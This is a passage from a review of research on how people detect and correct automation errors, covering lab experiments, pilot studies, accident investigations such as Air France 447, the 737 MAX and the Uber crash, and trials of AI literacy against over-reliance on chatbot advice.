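People also learned in different ways. Strickland and colleagues found a clear best model for 83 percent of the participants. Among those, the two-rate model was best for 17 to 48 percent, depending on the condition, and a model with no learning was best for 7 to 47 percent. A model that gives every past outcome equal weight was best for at most 9 percent in any condition. Two operators who have watched the same aid for the same time may thus hold very different beliefs about it, and an employer can't infer those beliefs from their experience. These results concern stated beliefs rather than reliance. The students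 also found out the right answer every time, which operators at work seldom do.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students search pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve them.

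An explanation of this kind can reassure operators without helping them catch errors. Suppose an operator is told that the aid sometimes mistakes shadows for soldiers. This helps if the operator then checks for shadows whenever the aid reports a soldier. But it also makes each mistake look understandable, and an operator who can't tell a misleading shadow from a real soldier will only find the aid's mistakes easier to excuse. Trainers who explain a system's weaknesses would do well to test whether operators then reject more of its wrong answers, as well as whether they trust it more.

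### Taking over by hand

Correcting an automation error often means doing the automation's job. A system's degree of automation is how much of that job it has taken over, and it is higher when the system handles later stages of the work or handles a stage more fully. In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that a higher degree of automation generally improves routine performance and lowers workload, but worsens operators' performance when the automation fails and they have to do the work manually.

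The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested this with the three AutoCAMS aids. Each student worked for five 40-minute blocks, the first by hand. The 42 students with an aid used it for the next three blocks and worked by hand again in the fifth. All the blocks contained the same kinds of fault, so the researchers could compare the fifth with the first.

The students diagnosed as accurately in the last block as in the first, whichever aid they had used, and they identified faults faster. Students whose aid had left the control work to them became considerably better at keeping the oxygen level within its limits, whether or not the aid had listed the steps, while those whose aid had done the control work for them got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this difference weak. It reached significance (*p* < 0.05) in a comparison that combined the two less automated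 groups.

The pattern makes sense if people keep the skills they go on using. All three aids supplied a diagnosis, but the students still checked more than 90 percent of the necessary readings, so they kept practising diagnosis. The students with the most automated aid had spent two hours without controlling anything by hand. Two hours is much too short to show what happens over years, and the result may reflect missed practice more than lost skill.

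An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), on a similar task, found the opposite. People took over better after using an aid that acted on its own unless they vetoed it, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues point out that this aid gave people a fixed time to veto its action, so the conditions also differed in time pressure.

### Workload, fatigue and trust before a failure

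The air traffic experiment in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined the operator's condition just before a failure. In three half-hour sessions, 204 students guided simulated aircraft through a sector. Of these, 102 used the more automated system, which detected conflicts between aircraft and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. The other 102 used the less automated system, which highlighted every pair at the same height on converging paths; the students had to decide which pairs would come too close and intervene. Both systems handled 24 conflicts and missed the same six.

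Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they resolved about as many as the other students. The students got no warning of these failures. In AutoCAMS, an alarm still sounded in the manual blocks, so that experiment measured correction with little need for detection. The air traffic measure combines detection and correction, because a student who resolved a conflict late may have noticed it late or acted slowly.

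Every three minutes the simulation paused, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers split each rating into two parts. If *x* is a student's average rating in the two pauses before a failure, *m* is that student's average over all 30 pauses, and *M* is the average of the whole sample, then

*x* − *M* = (*m* − *M*) + (*x* − *m*)

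The first part, *m* − *M*, shows whether this student generally feels busier or more tired than others. The second part, *x* − *m*, shows whether the student felt busier or more tired than usual at that moment. The researchers estimated one effect for the difference between people and another for the change within a person.

The table gives the factor by which the odds of resolving a missed conflict changed with each extra point on the rating scale. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

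| | Both systems together | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, compared with others | – | ÷ 1.21 | – |
| Workload, compared with own average | ÷ 1.75 | ÷ 2.02 | ÷ 1.51 |
| Fatigue, compared with others | ÷ 1.13 | ÷ 1.17 | – |
| Fatigue, compared with own average | ÷ 1.40 | ÷ 1.71 | – |
| Trust, compared with others | – | – | – |
| Trust, compared with own average | × 1.36 | × 1.54 | – |

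For example, a student who normally resolves 80 percent of missed conflicts has odds of 4 to 1 of resolving one. One extra point of workload divides those odds by 1.75, to about 2.3 to 1, so the student then resolves about 70 percent.

With the less automated system, students also took 5.76 seconds longer for each point by which their workload exceeded their own average. With the more automated system, students who were generally more engaged than others were 3.39 seconds faster per point of engagement. The paper is inconsistent about the workload effect for the more automated system, which the results and table present as a change within a person but the discussion describes as a difference between people.

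The researchers found no good evidence that the effects differed between the two systems, although the columns look different. A model that allowed the effects to depend on the system predicted performance no better than one that didn't. Where one column has a dash and the other has a number, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

Two measures can be related one way across people and the opposite way within each person. For example, a careful student might check every pair of aircraft, rate the workload at about 7 and catch most conflicts, while a casual one rates it at about 4 and catches fewer. Across the two students, higher workload goes with better performance. But when traffic builds up and each student's rating rises by two points, both miss more conflicts than usual. Comparing different people mixes the effect of workload with everything else that distinguishes them, such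 as skill, diligence and how they use a rating scale. Comparing each person with themselves removes those lasting differences, though it can still mix the effect of workload with whatever else changed at the same time, including the traffic.

Differences between people matter for deciding whom to hire, while changes within a person can inform when to offer a break or reduce the traffic. Here the changes within a person had the larger effects. Variation within people accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in whether students resolved a missed conflict and 85 percent of the variation in how fast they did it. Some of that must come from the conflicts themselves, since each student faced six different ones. Even so, choosing operators by their usual level of fatigue or workload would evidently leave most of the variation in place.

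The trust result may seem odd, because complacency research suggests that people who trust a system more will miss more of its failures. The researchers suggest that trust rose when students had learned to predict what the automation would do. But the result may not be stable. The same group had run an earlier experiment with 102 students, using the more automated system. In that experiment, rising trust went with slower responses to failures, and rising fatigue went with faster responses among students who were not generally tired. Neither finding reappeared in the later experiment.

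### A second failure

When failures come in quick succession, an operator absorbed in the first may neglect the next, which researchers call cognitive lock-up. Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center studied it in 85 students who monitored simulated displays like those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, then an engine. According to EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory*, students with better working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, were faster both to correct the first failure and to turn to the second. Working memory and sustained attention mattered more for the second failure than for the first.

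This would follow if each unfinished problem takes up some of the same limited working memory. People with more of it might handle one failure about as well as others do, and do better only when there are two. Researchers who test people with a single failure may therefore underestimate how much working memory matters.

Jipp proposes selecting operators with good working memory, training operators' working memory, and having the automation rank failures by priority. The results support selection better than training, because they show that people with better working memory reacted faster but don't show that improving someone's working memory would make them faster. Memory may also affect what people retain from their training. Frank and Kluge (2017) note in *Adaptive transfer in work settings* that earlier studies linked both memory and general mental ability to how well people use a skill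 after time has passed.

### Pilots in simulators

Nearly all of these participants were students or trainees with a few hours' practice. Even airline pilots with thousands of hours have gaps in their knowledge of their automation. Sarter and Woods (1994), in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II*, had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip with many events designed to test their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations but had more trouble predicting or explaining what it would do in unusual ones, particularly when time was short.

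Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, bring together this and later research. They define an automation surprise as the automation doing something the crew did not expect, or failing to do something they did. They found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the pilots' understanding of it has gaps and the displays give weak feedback. Pilots usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. Poor knowledge therefore also delayed detection, because pilots who did not know what the automation was about to do could not tell that it would be wrong. They might have had little time left to correct the problem once the aircraft's movement revealed it.

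Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they lacked the time to teach everything. They taught a set of basic modes, relied on "recipe" training more than they liked and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. One piece of advice was that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off." Turning the automation off corrects an error without explaining it, and works as long as the pilot notices the problem in time and can fly the aircraft by hand.

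Woods and Sarter would object to treating these gaps simply as a characteristic of pilots. They see them as a breakdown in coordination between the crew and the machine, and argue that pilots' expertise usually makes up for clumsy design. On this view, a system that takes longer to understand than any airline can spend teaching it has a design problem, even if more training would help.

Nikolic and Sarter (2007), in *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, followed pilots through detection, diagnosis and recovery. Twelve airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight beside a second pilot who was working with the researchers. The flight included three demanding events involving the automation. The researchers compared what the pilots did with an ideal path through the three phases, and questioned them afterwards about their knowledge of the system. The pilots seldom followed that path.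 They often detected disturbances late, and rarely tried to diagnose them because they lacked knowledge and time. Instead they used general, inefficient ways of recovering, and often relied on a high level of automation to deal with the consequences.

Putting off the diagnosis can be sensible, but an unexplained problem may return, particularly if the pilot hands control back to the system that caused it. Twelve pilots and three events are too few to show how common this is. The study also can't separate the effect of poor knowledge from that of time pressure, because the pilots had both.

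When an aid supplies the explanation, pilots may accept it even when their own senses contradict it. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the wing or the tail. The two kinds of icing call for different responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had an aid that identified where the ice was, and nine had an aid that told them what to do. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than those without an aid, mainly because they followed the aid although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The drop in performance was larger with the aid that told them what to do. It was also larger when the pilots were unfamiliar with the kind of icing, which suggests that knowing the symptoms gave them some protection.

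In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

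Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. Following along mentally may help maintain the skills, or pilots who already found the tasks hard may have been less inclined to follow along. Either way, an airline that checks only whether its pilots can hold a heading and an altitude by hand could pass a pilot who would keep relying on a broken instrument.

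## Accident investigations, incident reports and surveys

Accident investigators can study how experienced people deal with automation failures that most of their colleagues never meet. Unlike experimenters, they cannot choose when the automation fails or compare operators who differ in only one respect. They have one crew and one outcome, and must work out afterwards what the crew knew and where they were looking.

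### Where the 40 percent figure comes from

In Mining Weekly's *Complacency, complexity pose problems in pilot training*, a specialist at the South African airline Comair says that inadequate knowledge of automated systems was a factor in more than 40 percent of accidents and 30 percent of serious incidents between 2001 and 2009. The source appears to be the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers that advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its members read the official reports on 26 accidents that had happened since the FAA Human Factors Team (1996) studied the same subject. Investigators had identified "some type of knowledge deficit" in over 40 percent of these accidents (at least 11) and in 30 percent of 20 major incidents (six).

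In the specialist's version, the accidents go back to 1996, as Wings' *Is automation eroding pilots' skills* correctly reports. (The year 2001 may come from the panel's separate sample of 734 incident reports, which covers 2001 to 2007.) The panel chose accidents that involved managing the aircraft's flight path, so the 40 percent is a share of those accidents, not of all accidents. The panel's list of missing knowledge includes the modes of the autopilot and flight management system, but also teamwork, aerodynamics and recovery from unusual attitudes. The share of accidents involving poor knowledge of automation could therefore be well below 40 percent.

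Even a correct percentage would not show that poor knowledge causes accidents, because it says nothing about flights that ended safely. Let *a* be the share of accident flights on which the crew had some gap in knowledge, and *b* the share of all flights on which crews have the same gap. Accidents are then

[*a*/(1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

times as frequent with the gap as without it. Suppose *a* is 42 percent. If 10 percent of all crews have the gap, accidents are about 6.5 times as frequent among them. If 42 percent have it, it makes no difference, and if 70 percent have it, crews with the gap have accidents only about a third as often as other crews.

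Nobody knows *b*, but the panel had some evidence that it is high. Trained observers had watched crews from the cockpit on 9,155 ordinary flights, and the panel read more than 2,200 of their written accounts. Crews often failed to anticipate what the automation would do next, and observers rarely marked them down for it because it was so normal. Crews also commonly skipped part of the required cross-checking of entries in the flight management system. The panel thought crews had relaxed because the data were nearly always right. The skipped checks that investigators find in accidents therefore also happen on many safe flights.

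The same accounts give some evidence that knowledge matters. Among crews that observers rated poorly for their use of automation, those who also lacked knowledge were much more likely to deviate from the intended flight path. Crews who coped well when controllers changed their route usually knew more about the modes and planned further ahead. But the observers wrote their accounts after seeing how each flight turned out, so they may have been quicker to describe a pilot as lacking knowledge if the aircraft had missed an altitude restriction. The panel's sample also consisted of flights with especially good or especially bad ratings, which would make the difference look larger than it is among crews in general.

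### Sorting accidents by cause

*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006), written for the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, covers a wider range of failures. It lists 38, though its abstract gives the number as 37. Some were not accidents, such as the confusing buttons on video recorder remote controls. One author judged whether design, procedures, management or training had contributed to each failure, and found many examples of all four. The scheme has no category for the operator's knowledge or disposition, so the review can't show how often either contributes.

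The categories are also hard to separate. In 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the crew and the autopilot worked against each other. Sheridan and Nadler summarise the cause as the pilot's misunderstanding of how the automation worked. An investigator could also blame the training that left the pilot with that misunderstanding, or an autopilot that kept opposing the pilot. In response to the crash, the FAA commissioned its 1996 study of the interface between crews and automation.

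A 1985 China Airlines flight has even more possible explanations. Near the end of a tiring journey from Taipei, the Boeing 747 lost power in its rightmost engine and began to roll to the right. The autopilot countered the roll, which left the pilot few signs of how serious the problem was until the autopilot reached its limit. The aircraft then plunged to 9,500 feet before the pilot regained control. Sheridan and Nadler name fatigue and boredom, forgotten training to take over manually, and a lack of instrument indications. The flight could serve as an example of complacency, poor training or poor design.

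### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, as designed, and the pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. Less than five minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

The crew detected the first problem at once. An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls within seconds. However, according to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator, the crew never worked out the cause, which was simply a loss of reliable airspeed readings. The co-pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood this either. They therefore never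 made the correction, which was to lower the nose and keep it down.

The automation made the situation harder to understand. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the system treated its sensor readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, which made the right action seem wrong. The flight director, a display that shows steering guidance, also disappeared and reappeared, and at times its guidance was to raise the nose.

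The pilots did not understand their situation and lacked practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The airline and the regulators were responsible for providing that training. The designers had not included a display showing the crew that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. Complacency explains little here, because the crew responded immediately and never stopped trying to solve the problem.

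The BEA also examined earlier flights on which the same family of aircraft had lost its airspeed readings and landed safely. Few of those crews had carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure either, so skipping it can't by itself explain the crash. An investigator who studied only the accident flight might well have concluded that it could.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX accidents killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor's readings were wrong. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training.

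The first aircraft, operated by Lion Air, had the same fault on its previous flight, on 28 October 2018. That crew didn't know about MCAS either. They noticed that the nose kept going down, and the captain flipped two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. They flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the tail by hand. They corrected the automation error without knowing what caused it. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit and had no flying to do, may have helped them.

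The next day's crew also noticed the unwanted movement, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on the control wheel, but nobody cut the power. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea. KNKT, the Indonesian investigator, reported in 2019 that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for the crew to respond. It also criticised the first officer's command of emergency procedures and the previous crew's incomplete fault report, which did not mention the cutout switches.

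Comparing the two flights suggests that a crew could survive without knowing about MCAS if they recognised that an older procedure applied. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise this within seconds, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. Without the explanation that Boeing had withheld, the pilots had to work out what to do while dealing with several warnings at once.

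Before the Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin describing the symptoms of the fault and the switches that cut power to the electric trim. The crew used the switches but could not turn the tail's manual wheel, because the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still at take-off thrust. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing which switches to use was therefore not enough to correct the error. The American and French investigators, who had the same flight data, later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

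### The Uber test vehicle

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path until it was too late. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent unnecessary stops.

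The operator in the driving seat was supposed to watch the road but was streaming a television programme on a phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. Error management failed at the detection stage. Anyone who saw that the car was not slowing down could have braked without an explanation of the software's mistake. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

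This is the clearest case of complacency of the three, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on the crash. The car's internal camera showed the operator looking down for about a third of the trip, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone. However, a television programme could have distracted the operator whatever they thought of the car. The NTSB blamed the crash on the operator's distraction by the phone, and listed Uber's failure to address its operators' "automation complacency" among the contributing factors.

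Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators about five months before the crash, and it seldom reviewed the camera recordings. A second person might have noticed the pedestrian or the operator's phone. Prosecutors nevertheless declined to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

None of these investigations measured complacency potential. No one had given the operators a questionnaire before the accidents. An accident report can establish that an operator failed to monitor on one trip, but finding out whether some people do so habitually requires repeated observations of the same people.

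### What pilots report

Pilots report many less serious events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential programme run by NASA. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed 245 of these reports. The errors were the pilots' own rather than the automation's, but the reports show what alerts a crew to a problem. Air traffic controllers detected 53 percent of the errors, the pilot who had made the error 24 percent and the other pilot 19 percent. Of the errors that crews detected themselves, routine checks revealed 31 percent and alarms only 13 percent. (The thesis gives the number of errors detected by crews as 96 in one place and 120 in another, so these shares are approximate.) If crews find automation errors in the same way, the habit of checking when nothing seems wrong is more useful than being quick to notice alarms.

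Alexander also compared errors by the kind of thinking involved. Pilots themselves caught 12 of the 24 errors they made while reasoning through an unfamiliar situation, but only 3 of the 29 they made by misapplying a familiar rule. Alexander suggests that people look for signs that they are wrong when they are unsure of themselves, but not when they are applying a well-established rule. Gaps in an operator's knowledge may therefore be most dangerous when the operator is unaware of them.

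Incident reports are a biased sample, as Alexander acknowledges. Pilots who file one gain some protection from penalties, so they have the most reason to report an error that a controller has already seen. This inflates the share of errors that controllers appear to detect. Pilots seldom report slips they correct at once, and nobody can report an error that nobody noticed. The reports can therefore show how people detect errors, but not how often they fail to detect them.

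Surveys also reach pilots who have had no incident to report. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) asked 273 pilots at a major airline how they deal with automation. Many said they were deliberately suspicious of it. One wrote, "I use automation but I don't trust it," and others read each mode change aloud or switched to a simpler mode to stay involved. Many had developed these habits on their own rather than in training. About 85 percent reported flying by hand as much as conditions allowed.

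Such answers are encouraging, but people tend to describe themselves favourably. The same pilots were more critical of their colleagues. A captain who checked other pilots' flying reported that most of them did not back up the automation with raw data. Both descriptions could be accurate if careful pilots were more likely to answer, or if pilots notice other people's lapses more than their own. The survey did not include observations of how the respondents flew, so its results can't establish how accurate either description is.

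Pilots may report more reliably on the training they received. The PARC/CAST panel cites a Boeing survey of airline pilots around the world, published in 2013, in which 99 percent considered monitoring and cross-checking important. Only 47 percent said their recurrent training explicitly covered detecting and managing errors, and 19 percent said it covered the topic marginally or not at all.

### Hindsight and the charge of blame

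Investigators know how the flight ended, and this changes how they see everything before it. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who have learned an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, an effect called hindsight bias. Someone who knows that Air France 447 had stalled will hear the stall warning on the recording as the only sound that mattered, but the pilots heard it among other alarms and had reason to doubt their speed readings. One remedy would be to give other pilots the same information in the same order, without the outcome, and ask them what they would do.

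Blaming the operator can also delay a better solution. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, recount how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated landing accidents with the Boeing B-17 bomber during the Second World War. Pilots kept retracting the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps. Chapanis noticed that the two controls were identical and next to each other. He attached a rubber wheel to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control. The errors virtually disappeared, although the pilots were no more careful than before.

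Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more radical objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that "complacency" renames the outcome without explaining it. Defining the term doesn't always prevent this. Gawron notes that the Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in a lack of vigilance. Because this definition doesn't specify how much vigilance is enough, an investigator can still infer a lack of vigilance from the missed failure. Dekker and Hollnagel added that researchers can't prove such an explanation wrong, because they can find complacency behind almost any missed signal.

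In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are scientific concepts backed by many experiments. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, separately from how well the person performs. A theory that predicts low trust after a failure, for example, can be proved wrong. Sheridan was also wary of blaming operators. Two years earlier, he and Nadler had criticised the "blame game" in air traffic control and urged investigators to look first for faults in the system.

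The reply works better for trust than for complacency, which is not among the three concepts in its title. Researchers can measure trust before anything fails. They can do the same for complacency if they have a standard for checking, as in the Berlin experiments. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection therefore fails against the Uber case, where a camera recorded the operator's gaze before the crash. It succeeds against a report that infers complacency solely from the fact that a crew missed something. (Moray and Inagaki's separate objection, that even ideal monitoring misses some failures, applies to such a report as well.)

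### The 2024 exchange on automation failure

The dispute resumed in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, this time over what counts as an automation failure. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argued that researchers use the term too loosely, and proposed a classification that runs from broken hardware and faulty program logic to failures of communication between people and machines. They also doubted that findings from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex workplaces. In their own study, experienced nuclear operators had not performed worse after a failure when more of the work was automated.

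One critic replied that the study had only eight teams, too few to rule out such an effect, and that accidents show the problem is real. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reviews accidents of this kind. By the critic's count, 58 percent of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involved people who had lost track of what was happening while the automation was in control. The critic is right about the sample size. The accidents show that experienced operators can lose track in this way, but not that more automation makes this more likely, because the count has no comparison group of uneventful flights or of flights with less automation.

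The same critic objected that the classification presents some failures as operators' slips or misconceptions when they originate elsewhere. If an operator misunderstands a system, the system may be too complicated or the training too short. The critic preferred a model with a series of barriers between a failure and an accident, including display design, company policy and training, so that investigators ask why each barrier failed.

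Another contributor questioned how much explanation matters to the operator at the time, since a crew must first stabilise the aircraft and can leave maintenance staff to find the cause. The Lion Air crew of 28 October did this, but their incomplete report left the next crew without a warning. An explanation may therefore be vital to the next people who use the system, even if the current crew can do without it.

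This contributor also described a double bind in which companies introduce automation to remove human error, but when it fails, the courts hold a human responsible for not stepping in fast enough. Before calling anyone complacent, investigators should therefore ask whether a person with the available displays and knowledge could have recognised the failure, and whether they would then have had time to recover. For the Uber operator, the NTSB's answer to both questions was probably yes. For the Lion Air crew that crashed, the previous day's flight shows that recovery was possible, but the earlier crew had a third pilot with no other duties.

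## Trials of training and knowledge among users of AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis gets several paragraphs of confident prose, in which any wrong sentence looks like the rest. A pilot who doubts a speed reading can compare it with other instruments, but a chatbot user can check an answer only against what they already know or are willing to look up.

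Two kinds of knowledge might help AI users handle errors. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, where they tend to go wrong and how to use them. Much of it is therefore a general form of system knowledge. Subject expertise is knowledge of the task itself, such as medicine or algebra. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. For example, a good doctor may know almost nothing about language models.

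Earlier research suggested that AI literacy might reduce over-reliance on AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-rely on it, while those with the most knowledge were less prone. But people who know about AI also differ from others in ways such as education and occupation. To find out whether the knowledge itself helps, researchers have to teach it to some people and not to others, then plant errors in the AI's advice and count how many each group follows.

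### Physicians who had taken an AI course

In Pakistan, 44 physicians took part in the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

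Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the quality of the physicians' reasoning. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with flawed advice 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. The second group's figure includes three cases with sound advice. If that group did as well on those cases as the first group did overall, it got about 62 percent of the cases with flawed advice right.

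Some of those right answers may have come from physicians who never saw the wrong diagnosis, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The researchers also planted errors in half of the cases, which gave attentive physicians good reason to become suspicious, so rarer errors might well be harder to catch.

The trial shows that the course did not make physicians immune to bad advice, but not whether the course helped, because all of them had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. A companion trial with 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only people with AI training. To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to give it to some physicians only after the test.

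The scoring went beyond detection. Reviewers assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps the physician proposed, which together come close to measuring correction. They did not assess whether physicians could explain ChatGPT's errors.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. The numerical rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9), so their AI training had left room for improvement.

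The traffic light serves as a gauge, which text otherwise lacks. It shows physicians which answers to doubt, whereas a course can teach them only that some answers will be wrong. But the light is also automated, so if all three models share a misconception, it will be green beside a wrong diagnosis. The trial can't show what physicians would do in that case, and it doesn't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

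### Lessons in AI literacy

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well. The pupils then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four of which were wrong. They could accept each solution or reject it and choose another answer from four options.

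Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 48.7 percent of the wrong solutions, and the others accepted 55.9 percent. The published figures imply a confidence interval from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13, so the claim in the title is stronger than the data support, though a useful effect remains possible. The longer text had a clearer harmful effect, raising the share of correct solutions that pupils rejected from 19.1 to 36.8 percent.

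Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made pupils generally averse to ChatGPT, because averse pupils would also have rejected more wrong solutions. But with so few pupils, the results can't rule out a general aversion. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more correct ones. Both the text and longer decision times were associated with more rejection, but neither was clearly associated with better judgement about what to reject.

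The trial is especially useful because it separates rejecting a wrong answer from finding the right one. The table shows what the 36 pupils did with each wrong solution.

| Puzzle | Accepted the wrong solution | Rejected it but chose another wrong answer | Rejected it and chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs at a meeting | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| Ages of four girls | 21 | 5 | 10 |
| Two inaccurate clocks | 18 | 17 | 1 |
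| A faulty scale | 19 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 47 | 22 |

Pupils rejected a wrong solution 69 times and then found the right answer in 22 of those cases (32 percent). Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Pupils rejected 48 percent of the wrong solutions but corrected only 15 percent, so counting only rejections would overstate how well they handled the errors.

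A longer lesson with practice seems to do more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, they discussed faulty answers from a language model, predicted whether a given prompt (the instruction typed into a chatbot) would work, and improved it when it didn't. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but three of these left out information that the chatbot needed. The planted flaw was in the prompt, though it usually led to a poor answer.

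Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the flawed prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also matched the quality of the prompt more closely. Their final written answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. Clerc and colleagues report *p* = 0.04 for this difference from a rank-based test, but comparing the averages directly gives about 0.10.

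The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so a better science teacher could explain some of the difference. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been more diligent. Even so, the workshop probably had some effect on follow-up questions, because that difference is large and the pupils had practised asking them.

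This study also measured correction. After a flawed prompt, pupils in the workshop group who asked more follow-up questions wrote better final answers, but those in the comparison group who did so did not. Untrained pupils lost about four points out of 20 when they rewrote a good prompt, while trained pupils lost none. The workshop may have taught pupils what to ask for as well as when to ask.

The two studies differ in what AI literacy allowed people to do. The Estonian pupils faced a fixed screenshot, and knowing that ChatGPT predicts the next word is little help in finding a mistake in a puzzle. The French pupils could ask again, and someone who knows that a vague question produces a vague answer can improve an answer they could not have written themselves.

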